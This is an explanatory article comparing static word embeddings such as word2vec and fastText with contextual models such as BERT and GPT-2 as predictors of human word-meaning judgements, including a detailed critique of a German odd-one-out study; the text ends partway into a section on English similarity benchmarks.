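# Static word embeddings and contextual language models as predictors of human judgements of word meaning

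## Two kinds of word vector and how they are compared with human judgements

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents a word in a computer model of language. A program learns these vectors from a large body of text, and words with similar meanings end up with similar vectors. People can judge which words are alike, how concrete a word is and which word another brings to mind, so linguists and psychologists can measure how well the vectors predict these judgements.

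Two families of model produce word vectors. Static models such as word2vec, GloVe and fastText store one fixed vector for each word, so *bank* has the same vector in every sentence. Contextual language models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 compute a new vector that depends on the surrounding text each time a word occurs. Contextual models replaced static ones in most language technology soon after BERT appeared in 2018 because they did better on tasks such as question answering. Those tasks do not test which kind of vector better matches human judgements of word meaning, and experiments that do have favoured static vectors in some cases and contextual ones in others.

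Both kinds of word vector rely on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *From Word Types to Tokens and Back* (Apidianaki, 2023) traces the idea to the linguists Harris and Firth in the 1950s, and to Wittgenstein. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (Gupta and Jaggi, 2021) quotes Firth's well-known version: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". For example, *cup* and *mug* both occur near *coffee*, *handle* and *wash*, and a program that has only text can use that overlap to estimate how similar their meanings are. The estimate is imperfect because words with opposite meanings, such as *hot* and *cold*, also occur in nearly the same sentences.

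### How word2vec and fastText learn

Word2vec, which a Google team published in 2013, turns the hypothesis into a prediction task for a very small neural network. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) describe two versions in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. In the continuous bag-of-words version (CBOW), the network averages the vectors of the words around a gap and predicts the missing word. For the sentence *my dog is hairy*, it might average *my*, *is* and *hairy* to predict *dog*. The method is called a "bag" of words because averaging discards word order. The skip-gram version does the reverse, predicting *my*, *is* and *hairy* from *dog*. It also picks a random window width for each word, up to ten words on either side in the 2013 experiments, so training uses near neighbours more often than distant ones. Window width has some effect on what the vectors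 capture. Narrow windows tend to give similar vectors to words of the same kind, such as *cup* and *mug*, while wide ones favour words from the same scene, such as *cup* and *coffee*.

Skip-gram gives every word two vectors, one for when the word stands at the centre of a window and one for when it is a neighbour. Write w for the vector of the centre word and c for the vector of a neighbour. The probability that the network assigns to the neighbour is

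p(c | w) = exp(c · w) / Σ exp(x · w)

Here c · w is the dot product (matching entries multiplied, then added up), and the sum runs over the neighbour vectors x of all words in the vocabulary. Training raises the average logarithm of this probability over all the centre–neighbour pairs in the text.

The sum makes this impractical. A vocabulary can hold anything from a hundred thousand to ten million words, and each training step would need a dot product with every one of them. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, therefore replaced the formula with a cheaper objective, which they named negative sampling. For each real pair the program draws k random "noise" words, with neighbour vectors n₁ to nₖ, and maximises

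log σ(c · w) + log σ(−n₁ · w) + … + log σ(−nₖ · w)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term with c grows as the vectors of a true pair point in more similar directions, and the terms with n grow as w turns away from the noise words. Each step in effect classifies word pairs as real neighbours or random ones. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 noise words work well for small training sets and as few as 2 to 5 for large ones.

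Two adjustments keep very common words from dominating training. The program draws noise words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 100 times as common as another is drawn only about 32 times as often. Before training, it also deletes each occurrence of a frequent word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is about 0.00001. A word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences.

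*Cup* and *mug* get similar vectors because the training objective favours large dot products between each of them and the vectors of the same neighbouring words, although it doesn't refer to meaning. GloVe produces much the same kind of vector by fitting it to a table of how often words occur together.

FastText, from Facebook's AI lab, builds a word's vector from the vectors of its parts, whereas word2vec treats *dog* and *dogs* as unrelated entries. In *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016) learn a vector for every character n-gram, here a string of three to six characters, and add these up to get the word's vector. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists the three-character pieces of *where* as *whe*, *her* and *ere*, plus *wh* with a mark for the start of the word and *re* with a mark for its end. The marks distinguish the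 *her* inside *where* from the word *her*. With the longer pieces and one extra vector for the whole word, the sum for *where* has fifteen vectors.

Rare words benefit from this because they share pieces with common ones, and even a word that never occurred in training gets a vector. German *Tischtennis* (table tennis) shares part of its spelling with *Tennis*, so their vectors are partly built from the same pieces. Bojanowski and colleagues compared the vectors with human ratings of word pairs, on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement. FastText scored 70 against skip-gram's 61 on one German set, and 47 against 43 on a set of rare English words. On a set of common English words it did no better (71 against 72).

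Static models all have the limitation that they represent a word's different senses with a single vector. Apidianaki gives the example of *mouse*, whose vector is close to *rat* and *cat* but also to *keyboard*, and so pulls unrelated words towards each other.

### From tokens to contextual vectors

BERT and GPT-2 are transformers, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Before either model processes a text, a tokeniser cuts it into subword tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 in BERT and 50,257 in GPT-2. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones. Potts's Stanford lecture slides, *Distributed word representations*, give the example of *kitten*, which becomes *kit* plus *ten*.

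The model then looks up a stored vector for each token in a table, much as word2vec does. This is the input-layer vector, also called layer 0. The model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because the rest of the network would otherwise have no information about word order. BERT also adds a third vector that marks which of two text segments the token belongs to.

What happens next makes the vector contextual. Take *dog* in *my dog is hairy*. From the current vector of *dog* the first layer computes a "query", and from each of the four tokens it computes a "key" and a "value", in each case by multiplying with a matrix learned in training. The dot product of the query with a token's key, divided by the square root of the key's length, gives that token a score. The softmax function turns the four scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for *dog* is the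 sum of the four value vectors under those weights. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d for the length of a key, this reads

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Several such computations, called heads, run in parallel. The layer adds their result to the vector that came in, passes the sum through a small feed-forward network that treats each position separately, and adds the network's output to that sum. The vector for *dog* now contains information from *my*, *is* and *hairy*. Each later layer repeats the procedure on the vectors from the layer before. The smaller BERT has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, and the larger has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers. GPT-2 came in four sizes, from 12 layers to 48.

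BERT computes each token's vector from the whole text, while GPT-2 uses only the token itself and the tokens to its left. In each layer, GPT-2 sets the attention scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero.

### One sentence, two training objectives

This difference follows from what each model has to predict. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on a masked objective, which resembles a fill-in-the-gap test. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random. If it picks *hairy* in *my dog is hairy*, it replaces the word with a neutral placeholder 80% of the time and with a random word 10% of the time (*my dog is apple*), and leaves it unchanged the other 10%. BERT must then assign a high probability to *hairy* from the vector at that position. Because any token may be the one to predict or a random substitute, BERT has to keep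 a context-based vector for every token. Devlin and colleagues also trained it to classify whether one passage directly follows another.

GPT-2 has the next-token objective. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, write the probability of a text as a product of steps, which for the example gives

p(my dog is hairy) = p(my) × p(dog | my) × p(is | my dog) × p(hairy | my dog is)

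Training raises the logarithm of each factor. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced the model, describes the task as predicting the next word "given all of the previous words".

BERT and GPT-2 predict *hairy*, the last word, from the same context. But to predict *dog*, BERT can use both *my* before it and *is hairy* after it, which limit the likely words to animals, people and a few body parts. GPT-2 can use only *my*, so it must spread its probability over everything a person can own or be related to.

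The same restriction applies when a researcher reads vectors out of the finished model. Apidianaki illustrates contextual vectors with the sentences *There is a bug in my soup* and *There is a bug in my code*. A contextual model should produce different vectors for *bug* in these sentences. BERT does, but GPT-2 produces the same vector in both because the sentences differ only after *bug*.

BERT and GPT-2 also learned from different text. BERT was trained on a collection of books and English Wikipedia, totalling 3.3 billion words. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages, from which Radford and colleagues had removed Wikipedia. A difference in how well the two models predict a set of human judgements can therefore come from their training text as well as their training objectives.

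### Three ways to get one vector per word

Most human judgements are of words without a sentence, such as ratings of how concrete *dog* is. A static model has one vector per word to compare with these judgements, but a contextual model has many. For a one-token word that occurs in 100 sentences, the smaller BERT yields 1,300 vectors, one for each sentence at each of its 12 layers and at layer 0. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), Ethayarajh found that a single fixed vector could account for, on average, less than 5% of the variation among a word's contextual vectors in every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo. However, most of this variation between sentences may be irrelevant to what people have in mind when they judge a word by itself. Single vectors that Ethayarajh extracted from the lower layers of the same models did better than GloVe and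 fastText on many benchmarks.

Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, set out the routes that researchers have taken to a single vector:

- Read the input layer. The stored token vector exists before any attention takes place, so it is static in the same sense as a word2vec vector. Words of several tokens need an average over their pieces. There is a small trap here, which Potts points out: if the researcher reads layer 0 from the running model instead of looking up the table, the position vector is already in it, and the numbers change with the word's place in the sentence.
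- Feed the word in alone, as if it were a complete text, and take the vector from one of the higher layers. This is quick, but Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, call it an unnatural input, because the model will hardly ever have met a single word by itself in training.
- Pool over many sentences. The researcher collects sentences that contain the word, runs each through the model, and combines the vectors, usually by averaging, into one pooled vector. The choice of layer and the number of sentences both affect the result.

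Averaging is still common with newer and larger models, according to *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025). The three routes give different vectors from the same model, so "BERT's vector for *dog*" is ambiguous unless the route is specified.

### What people are asked to do

The oldest kind of human data is the pair rating. Participants rate numerically how close two words are in meaning, and the experimenter averages the ratings over participants. Bommasani and colleagues use four sets of pair ratings: RG-65, WordSim-353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500. The number in each name is its number of pairs, for a total of 4,917.

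The sets differ in the kind of closeness they measure. Words are similar if they name the same kind of thing, as *cup* and *mug* do. They are related if they have any association, so *cup* and *coffee* are related even though one is a container and the other a drink. SimLex-999 measures only similarity, as Gupta and Jaggi note when they choose it for a closer test, while WordSim-353 mixes the two. A model whose vectors put *coffee* next to *cup* can therefore do well on WordSim-353 and badly on SimLex-999.

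Other tasks do not ask participants to rate pairs of words. In an odd-one-out task, participants see three words and pick the one that fits least. The similarity of two words is measured by how often, across many triples containing both, neither is picked. Norms are average ratings of single words, such as how concrete, how pleasant or how strongly tied to smell a word is. In free association, participants read a cue word and write down the first word that comes to mind, and the share of people who answer *cat* to *dog* gives the strength of that link. Priming experiments measure response times. People recognise *nurse* as a real word some milliseconds faster after *doctor* than after an unrelated word, and the size of the difference indicates how closely *doctor* and *nurse* are connected. Some studies show one word in two sentences and ask whether it means the same in both, which is the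 only one of these tasks that a static vector cannot handle even in principle.

### Scoring a model against people

For pairs of words, the standard measure on the model's side is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) it is 24 / 25 = 0.96. Doubling every number in u doesn't change the cosine, because it depends only on direction. Raw cosines are hard to interpret across models, particularly because the vectors of many contextual models lie in a narrow cone. This property, called anisotropy, gives even unrelated words high cosines.

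Spearman correlation gets round the difference in units between cosines and ratings. It discards the values and keeps the order. The researcher ranks all pairs by human rating, ranks them again by cosine, and takes the difference d between the two ranks of each pair. For n pairs without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0.

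Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, extends this comparison from a hand-picked list of pairs to every pair in a set of words. For each system, the researcher builds a table of distances between the same words, then correlates the tables. The method is appealing because the systems need to share only the words. Researchers can compare word2vec vectors, which may have 300 numbers, with BERT's, which have 768, and can compare either with a participant's choices, which are not vectors.

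Suppose the words are *cup*, *mug*, *coffee* and *dog*, which make six pairs. The numbers below are invented. The human column gives average dissimilarity from 0 (same) to 1 (nothing alike), and the model column gives 1 minus the cosine.

| Pair | People | Rank | Model | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup – mug | 0.10 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 | 1 |
| mug – coffee | 0.55 | 2 | 0.35 | 3 | 1 |
| cup – coffee | 0.60 | 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
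| coffee – dog | 0.85 | 4 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| cup – dog | 0.90 | 5 | 0.70 | 4 | 1 |
| mug – dog | 0.95 | 6 | 0.80 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 8) / (6 × 35) = 0.77. Most of the drop below 1 comes from *cup* and *coffee*. The invented model ranks this pair closest, as expected if its vectors reflect relatedness, whereas people judged similarity.

A value of 0.77 from four words is still weak evidence. The six pairs are not independent, since each word appears in three of them, so the usual significance tests do not apply. Researchers instead shuffle the word labels of one table many times and count how often the match is at least as good as with the real labels. Four words allow only 24 labellings, so even a perfect match would turn up by chance at least once in 24. Real studies need dozens of words or more.

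A norm such as concreteness applies to a single word, so there is no pair of vectors to take a cosine of, and researchers use regression instead. They fit one weight for each position in the vector so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the human rating, then predict the ratings of words left out of the fitting. Testing on held-out words is essential because a regression with 768 weights can reproduce almost any set of ratings for the few hundred words it was fitted to. Most studies also penalise large weights to reduce this overfitting.

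Regression and cosine can rank the same two models differently. Cosine uses the vectors unchanged, so dimensions with larger values affect it more, whereas regression can predict concreteness from a few dimensions that hardly affect the cosine. A poor result with cosines shows that the information does not dominate the space, but the vectors may still contain it.

A model can't be expected to reach a correlation of 1 with human ratings, because people disagree with each other and their own judgements change from day to day. The best score possible given this disagreement is called the noise ceiling. One way to estimate it is to split the participants into two random halves and correlate the halves' average ratings. If that correlation is 0.60, a standard correction for each half containing only half the people, 2r / (1 + r), gives a reliability of 0.75 for the full average. The ceiling is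 the square root of that, about 0.87. Even a model that matched people's true average opinion exactly would score only about 0.87 against the measured average, so a model that scores 0.80 is only about 0.07 below the limit.

In RSA, researchers more often give the ceiling as a range. They correlate each participant's table with the average of all the others for the lower end, and with the average of everyone, including that participant, for the upper end. Many word-rating studies instead report the typical agreement between two raters, which readers sometimes mistake for a ceiling, though it is usually well below the real ceiling. A model is compared with the average of many raters, which is much less noisy than any single person's ratings, so its score can exceed the typical agreement between raters and still leave considerable room for improvement.

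## Forty German nouns: an odd-one-out experiment with five models

In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) gave 40 German speakers triplets of nouns and asked them which noun in each triplet fits least. They then used RSA to measure how well the word vectors of five German models, including word2vec, fastText, BERT and GPT-2, match these choices. Word2vec and fastText matched them much better than BERT did, and BERT matched them better than GPT-2. The researchers also traced part of the match between people and models to a single property, concreteness, which separates nouns like *table* from nouns like *justice*.

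### From 9,880 choices to 780 similarities

Iaia and colleagues used spectral clustering to group 811 German nouns by their fastText vectors. They chose their 40 nouns from a single group, to keep the words fairly close in meaning, and picked ones that ranged from abstract to concrete. To control for word frequency, they varied it independently of concreteness. All the nouns have five to nine letters. The researchers also controlled for OLD20, a measure of how unusual a word's spelling is, calculated as the average number of letter changes between the word and its 20 nearest neighbours in spelling.

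Forty nouns make 9,880 different triplets. Each participant judged 247 of them, so the experiment covered every triplet exactly once.

The procedure comes from Turini and Võ (2022), *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations*, who used it with 45 household objects. They deliberately didn't define similarity for participants, because they wanted the basis for comparison to vary with the third item in a triplet. In their example, *cat* and *elephant* go together when the third word is *table*, because both are animals, but when it is *dog*, *elephant* is the odd one out because it is the only animal that isn't a pet.

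Each choice scores three pairs. If a participant sees *table*, *justice* and *love* and picks *table*, the pair *justice–love* scores 1, and the pairs *table–justice* and *table–love* score 0. Each pair occurs in 38 triplets, one for each of the other nouns. Its similarity is the share of those triplets in which the participant kept the pair together, so a pair kept together 19 times gets 0.50. The similarities for all 780 pairs make up the table used for RSA.

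These similarities only show how close a pair is relative to the other pairs in the set. Each triplet gives one pair a 1 and the other two pairs a 0, so the average over all pairs is always one third, whether the 40 nouns are near-synonyms or have nothing in common. The task also mixes similarity with relatedness, which SimLex-999 separates. Turini and Võ found that people tended to group objects from the same room, a form of relatedness, for words as well as for pictures.

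A set of nouns that differ mainly in concreteness also encourages participants to sort by concreteness. Suppose that 20 of the nouns were clearly concrete and 20 clearly abstract. Then 7,600 of the 9,880 triplets, or 77%, would contain two nouns of one kind and one of the other, and the odd one out would be obvious. A participant who always picked that noun, and guessed when all three were of the same kind, would keep two concrete nouns together in about 68% of the triplets that contain them both and would never keep a concrete noun with an abstract one. The real nouns lie on a continuous scale and the participants surely used other grounds as well, but with this design concreteness has a good chance of showing up in their choices.

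After judging the triplets, the same 40 people rated how concrete each noun is. Iaia and colleagues turned these ratings into a second table, in which the distance between two nouns is the difference between their ratings. They built similar tables for word frequency, word length and OLD20.

### How the five models scored

A model's score is the Spearman correlation between its table of cosine distances and the participants' table. Iaia and colleagues also calculated partial correlations between each model's table and the tables for concreteness and the other features. A partial correlation measures how closely two tables agree after removing what both share with the remaining features. This helps show whether a model's distances follow concreteness itself or, say, the shorter length of the concrete nouns.

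| | Match with people's choices (ρ) | Distances follow concreteness | Distances follow word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.53 | yes | yes |
| fastText | 0.51 | yes | yes |
| BERT large | 0.37 | yes | yes |
| BERT base | 0.24 | yes | yes |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | no | no |
| People | – | yes (0.53) | no |

All five correlations are statistically significant, but their sizes differ a lot. Word2vec's ranking of the 780 pairs shares about 28% of its variance with the participants' ranking (the squared correlation), while GPT-2's shares 2%. The gap of 0.02 between word2vec and fastText is too small to be meaningful with only 40 words.

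The last row shows that the participants' choices correlate at 0.53 with concreteness ratings, which give each noun a single number. Word2vec, with hundreds of numbers per noun, does no better. The comparison somewhat favours concreteness, because the same participants gave the ratings just after judging 247 triplets of nouns that differ in concreteness. Still, a model that captured only how concrete each noun is could have matched the best score in the table.

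In word2vec, fastText and both BERTs, frequent nouns tend to lie nearer to other frequent nouns than to rare ones, even after allowing for the other features. The participants did not group nouns by frequency. GPT-2's distances instead follow word length and OLD20, so nouns with similar lengths or spelling patterns tend to have similar vectors. This probably has something to do with how GPT-2's tokeniser splits words, which is one of several possible reasons for its low score discussed in a later section.

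### Removing concreteness from the vectors

Even if a model and a group of people both arrange nouns by concreteness, they could agree for other reasons. To measure how much of the agreement depends on concreteness, Iaia and colleagues removed concreteness from the vectors and repeated the comparison. They took the method from *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (Oota, Çelik and colleagues, 2023), a study of how well language models predict brain activity during reading and listening.

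The method uses a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The regression runs in the opposite direction from the one that researchers use to predict ratings: it predicts the vector from the feature. Write fᵢ for the concreteness of noun i, measured from the average noun, and wᵢ for its vector. The regression looks for a single vector θ, with one weight for each position in the word vectors, that makes

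Σ |wᵢ − fᵢ θ|² + λ |θ|²

as small as possible, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With only one feature, the solution is

θ = Σ fᵢ wᵢ / (Σ fᵢ² + λ)

The new vector of noun i is wᵢ − fᵢ θ, its original vector minus the prediction. Every noun's vector is therefore reduced by a multiple of the same vector θ, and this multiple is larger in magnitude for nouns with more extreme concreteness.

In an invented example, one position of the vectors is 3 for *cup*, 1 for *mug*, −1 for *justice* and −3 for *love*, and concreteness is 1 for the two objects and −1 for the two abstract nouns. Without a penalty, θ is (3 + 1 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 2. Subtracting 2 from the objects and adding 2 to the abstract nouns leaves 1, −1, 1 and −1. The position still separates *cup* from *mug*, but the average is now 0 for both kinds of noun. With a penalty of λ = 1, θ is only 8 / 5 = 1.6, and the average is still slightly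 higher for the objects than for the abstract nouns.

Predicting the vectors from concreteness suits a set of only forty nouns because the regression fits one weight at a time. Forty nouns are too few to estimate the several hundred weights needed to predict concreteness from the vectors.

Removing concreteness lowered the match with people for all five models, by 20.6% on average and by 26% for word2vec, whose correlation fell from 0.53 to about 0.39. Iaia and colleagues did the same with word frequency, word length and OLD20, and none of these removals lowered the match by a comparable amount. These controls rule out the explanation that subtracting any feature damages the vectors. They are not very demanding, though, because the participants' choices didn't follow frequency, length or spelling to begin with, so there was little reason to expect that removing these would lower the match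 much.

The study's abstract describes the alignment as "substantially driven by concreteness". Removing concreteness lowers the match by about a fifth, which is a substantial share for one property, but about four fifths remains, even in a set of nouns that the researchers chose for their range of concreteness. The drop doesn't explain the ranking of the models either. Word2vec scores about 0.39 without concreteness, still slightly higher than BERT large with it, at 0.37. A drop of a fifth from GPT-2's 0.14 would be less than 0.03.

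An early version of the study, the conference poster *Concreteness is inherent to human and language model word meaning* by Wiebers, Iaia and colleagues, compared the participants' choices with fastText alone. Adding concreteness as a second predictor beside the fastText distances significantly improved predictions of the choices, while adding frequency, length or OLD20 did not help in the same way. So fastText's vectors contain some information about concreteness, which is why removing it makes the predictions worse, but cosine distance gives it less weight than people do.

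There is good evidence that a single vector can hold most of the information about concreteness. In *On the Geometry of Concreteness*, Wartena (2022) used German fastText vectors for 3,281 nouns to calculate two directions, one from the average noun towards the average concrete noun and the other from the average noun towards the average abstract noun. These directions need not be opposites, since the two groups leave out the nouns in the middle, but their cosine was −0.92, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. Concreteness therefore varies roughly along a straight line in the space of fastText vectors, which makes subtracting multiples of one vector a suitable way to remove it.

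Even so, some traces of concreteness can survive the removal. Wartena also tried to move ambiguous words along the line, for example pushing *Schule* (school) towards *Schulgebäude* (school building) by adding concreteness to its vector. The similarity hardly improved, which suggests that a building and an institution differ in much more than their position on this line. Iaia and colleagues took their method from Oota and colleagues, who predicted brain activity with a linear model and point out that linear removal suits linear prediction. But Iaia and colleagues used cosine distance, which is not linear in the vectors. If, for example, very concrete and very abstract nouns both differ from middling ones in the same way, the regression will miss this, but the pattern can still affect the cosines. The 20.6% could therefore understate the role of concreteness.

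The opposite error is also possible, because subtracting concreteness removes whatever varies with it in these 40 nouns. The most obvious candidate is imageability, which is how easily a word calls up a picture. It correlated with concreteness at 0.93, so each accounts for about 86% of the variance in the other. The subtraction therefore removes nearly all of what imageability would explain, and the test cannot show which of the two the participants relied on. This is harmless for many purposes, since psychologists often treat the two ratings as near-equivalents, but "driven by concreteness" should be read as "driven by concreteness or something that varies closely with it".

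### How much weight the ranking can bear

The ranking is limited most by its lack of contextual vectors. Iaia and colleagues took the BERT and GPT-2 vectors from the input layer, the lookup table with which each model begins its computation, so all five sets of vectors are static. The word2vec and fastText vectors matched the human judgements better than these input vectors did. This result cannot show that static vectors are better than contextual ones, and it doesn't contradict Ethayarajh's good results with the lower layers of BERT and GPT-2.

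Taking word vectors from the input layer was defensible for nouns without a sentence, since it avoids feeding the models an unnatural one-word text. But it leaves out nearly everything that the transformers learned to do with a word. In *BERT large*, the 24 layers influence the result only indirectly, through their effect on the lookup table during training. *Distinguishing concreteness differences in LLM representations*, which trained simple classifiers on the layers of two newer model families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, found that shallow layers separate very concrete from very abstract words well, but that finer distinctions are harder. Iaia and colleagues contrast their null result for GPT-2 and concreteness with work by Bruera (2023) that used GPT-2's representations of words in context.

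The selection of the nouns is another possible source of bias. All 40 came from one fastText cluster, which probably lowered fastText's score. In a mixed set, much of that score could come from large, easy differences, such as that between tools and emotions. Within one cluster those differences are mostly absent, so the score depends on small ones. Restricting the range of a measure like this usually lowers its correlation with other measures. A noun is also more likely to end up in the cluster if fastText overestimates its similarity to the others, so the set probably contains more of fastText's mistakes than a random sample would. Word2vec's vectors resemble fastText's, so its score should also be lowered to some extent, while the vectors of BERT and GPT-2 were not used in the selection. The clustering is therefore a poor explanation for the lead of the static models.

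This selection of nouns may, however, have exaggerated the role of concreteness. The nouns were chosen to differ in concreteness but differed little in topic, so both people and models had fewer other differences on which to base their judgements. Concreteness would presumably matter less in a set with animals, furniture, professions and feelings.

The concreteness values raise a more serious worry. Iaia and colleagues picked nouns along the scale from abstract to concrete using the norms in *Automatically Generated Affective Norms of Abstractness, Arousal, Imageability and Valence* (Köper and Schulte im Walde, 2016), which cover 350,000 German words. People did not rate most of these words; an algorithm computed the norms from skip-gram word2vec vectors. The algorithm builds one list of typically concrete words and another of typically abstract words, adding words one by one to fit a few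 thousand human ratings as well as possible. A new word's value is the sum of its similarities to the words on one list minus the sum of its similarities to those on the other. On words that the algorithm had not used, the values correlated with human ratings at 0.825.

That is accurate enough for most uses, but it means that the 40 nouns were selected for their spread along a concreteness scale derived from word2vec vectors. A noun that people find concrete, but whose word2vec vector lies among those of abstract words, would have received a misleading value. The selection therefore tends to favour static vectors, at least to the extent that different word2vec models make the same mistakes. The removal test used the same norms, so its regression subtracted a feature that word2vec vectors had helped to define. This could be one reason why word2vec lost more than any other model. The imageability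 norms come from the same algorithm and vectors, which may have raised their correlation of 0.93 with the concreteness norms. The participants' own ratings do not have this problem, and they confirm that concreteness shaped the choices. Measuring how much of word2vec's and fastText's lead comes from the selection would require a new set of nouns.

Word2vec's vocabulary lacked four of the 40 nouns. The remaining 36 make 630 pairs instead of 780, so its test differed somewhat from that of the other models. The four missing nouns may also have been harder, since words missing from a vocabulary are usually rare. This is another reason not to read anything into word2vec's narrow lead over fastText. FastText has no such gaps, which is a practical advantage in German because the language has many compounds.

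### What a perfect model would score

Iaia and colleagues give no noise ceiling, so it is unclear whether 0.53 is a mediocre score or close to the best possible. A ceiling is hard to calculate because only one person judged each triplet, and there are no other answers to compare with an unusual choice.

The best available comparison is *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, which includes 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about pictures of objects. For triplets that many people judged, the ceiling was about 68%. A model that always predicted the most common choice would be right that often, while guessing would be right a third of the time. When the same people saw a triplet again after 16 to 20 others, the ceiling rose to about 86%, so a good part of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people. Agreement could well be lower for nouns from a single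 cluster, many of them abstract, than for pictures of everyday objects.

Averaging over 38 triplets removes some of this noise. If the researchers assigned the triplets at random, as Turini and Võ did, about 25 different people contributed to the similarity of a typical pair. The standard error of a pair's share is at most √(p(1 − p) / 38), or about 0.08 for a pair with the average share of one third. Whether that is large depends on how much the pairs really differ. If the 780 shares had a standard deviation of 0.15, an invented but plausible figure, noise would make up as much as a quarter of their variance. The reliability would then be about 0.74 and the ceiling about 0.86. Under these assumptions, word2vec would reach roughly 60% of what a perfect model could.

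The existing data would allow a better estimate of the noise ceiling. One could split each pair's 38 triplets into two halves of 19, calculate the similarities separately for each half, and correlate them. The result would be somewhat too low, because the halves contain different third words, but it would give a lower bound on the ceiling. Noise in the participants' table lowers all five correlations in about the same proportion, so it has little effect on the order of the models.

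The choice of words is another source of noise. A different set of 40 nouns would have given different scores, and with so few nouns the difference could be considerable. The 780 pairs are not independent, so they reduce this noise less than 780 independent pairs would. The significance tests for the removal of concreteness call for the same caution. Iaia and colleagues used Williams' test, a standard way to compare two correlations that share a variable, and in its usual form it assumes independent observations. The gap between word2vec (0.53) and GPT-2 (0.14) is wide enough to remain despite considerable noise of this kind, but the gap between BERT base (0.24) and GPT-2 may not be.

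### Which GPT-2?

The web address that Iaia and colleagues print for their GPT-2 model leads to *bert-base-german-uncased*, a German BERT that the Bavarian State Library published. The model-sharing site Hugging Face lists it as a fill-mask model, so it is a masked model and not an autoregressive one. If the address is correct, the study tested a third BERT instead of GPT-2 and did not compare the two families.

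A copying error is more likely. The library publishes a real German GPT-2 under the same account name, DBMDZ's *German GPT-2 model* (2020), and the two addresses differ only in their last part. The results weakly support this explanation, because the model called GPT-2 is the only one of the five whose distances follow spelling and length instead of concreteness and frequency, which would be odd for another BERT. But only the researchers' code would show which model they ran, and anyone who repeats the analysis from the printed address will get the wrong one.

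If the study used the library's GPT-2, the model is small, with 137 million parameters. DBMDZ trained it on nearly the same texts as its own German BERT, so comparing the two would hold the training text almost constant, which is not possible with the English BERT and GPT-2. Larger German models of the GPT-2 type were also available, including one with 358 million parameters that CSSE (2024), a computing group at the University of Magdeburg, released in November 2024. Iaia and colleagues tested two sizes of BERT but only one of GPT-2, so their study cannot show whether a larger autoregressive model would also have scored higher.

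For BERT, the larger model did better by 0.13. This is only one pair of models, and such models can differ in more than the size of their input vectors. Broader evidence makes an effect of size plausible. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared human similarity judgements with the representations of many language models and found that the number of dimensions in a model's vectors was one of the strong predictors of a good match. The result also held for 213 emotion words such as *dread* and *rage*, so it isn't confined to concrete nouns. Models with longer context windows and models trained to follow instructions also matched people better.

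### Later versions and related tests

The study has appeared as a poster, a conference paper, a longer paper and a talk, all based on the same 40 participants and 9,880 choices. The comparison grew from fastText alone to five models. No replication with other nouns or participants seems to have come out by late 2026.

A wider test in German would be easy to run because suitable ratings exist. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026) uses German versions of WordSim-353 (350 word pairs) and SimLex-999 (999 pairs) to compare fastText with BGE-M3, a newer multilingual contextual model. The five models of Iaia and colleagues could be tested on the same pairs, whose words nobody had selected with fastText or word2vec.

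Yao, Duan and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the finding about concreteness in *Do LLMs Encode Human-Aligned Representations of Semantic Concreteness?*, a study of larger language models and the brain. When they switched off the units that respond to concreteness, the models' predictions of brain activity worsened more than when they switched off random units. Switching off random units is a stricter control than removing word length or spelling, because it shows how much damage any intervention of this kind does. The experiment measured brain activity, not odd-one-out choices, so it supports the general idea that concreteness links models to people but does not test the ranking of the five models.

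## Word-similarity benchmarks: when pooled BERT vectors win and when static vectors win

The experiment with forty German nouns did not test BERT's contextual layers, because Iaia and colleagues took every model's vectors from its input layer. Other researchers have tested those layers on lists of word pairs that people had rated for closeness of meaning. In two of three large comparisons from 2020 to 2022, BERT's vectors, reduced to one per word, usually matched human ratings better than word2vec, GloVe or fastText did. In the third, which tested far more static models, static vectors did better on most data sets. The results differ mainly because the researchers compared BERT with different static vectors, and partly because some lists measure similarity and others measure relatedness.

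### What the raters judged

Five English lists recur in this work.

| List | Pairs | What raters did | What it mostly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
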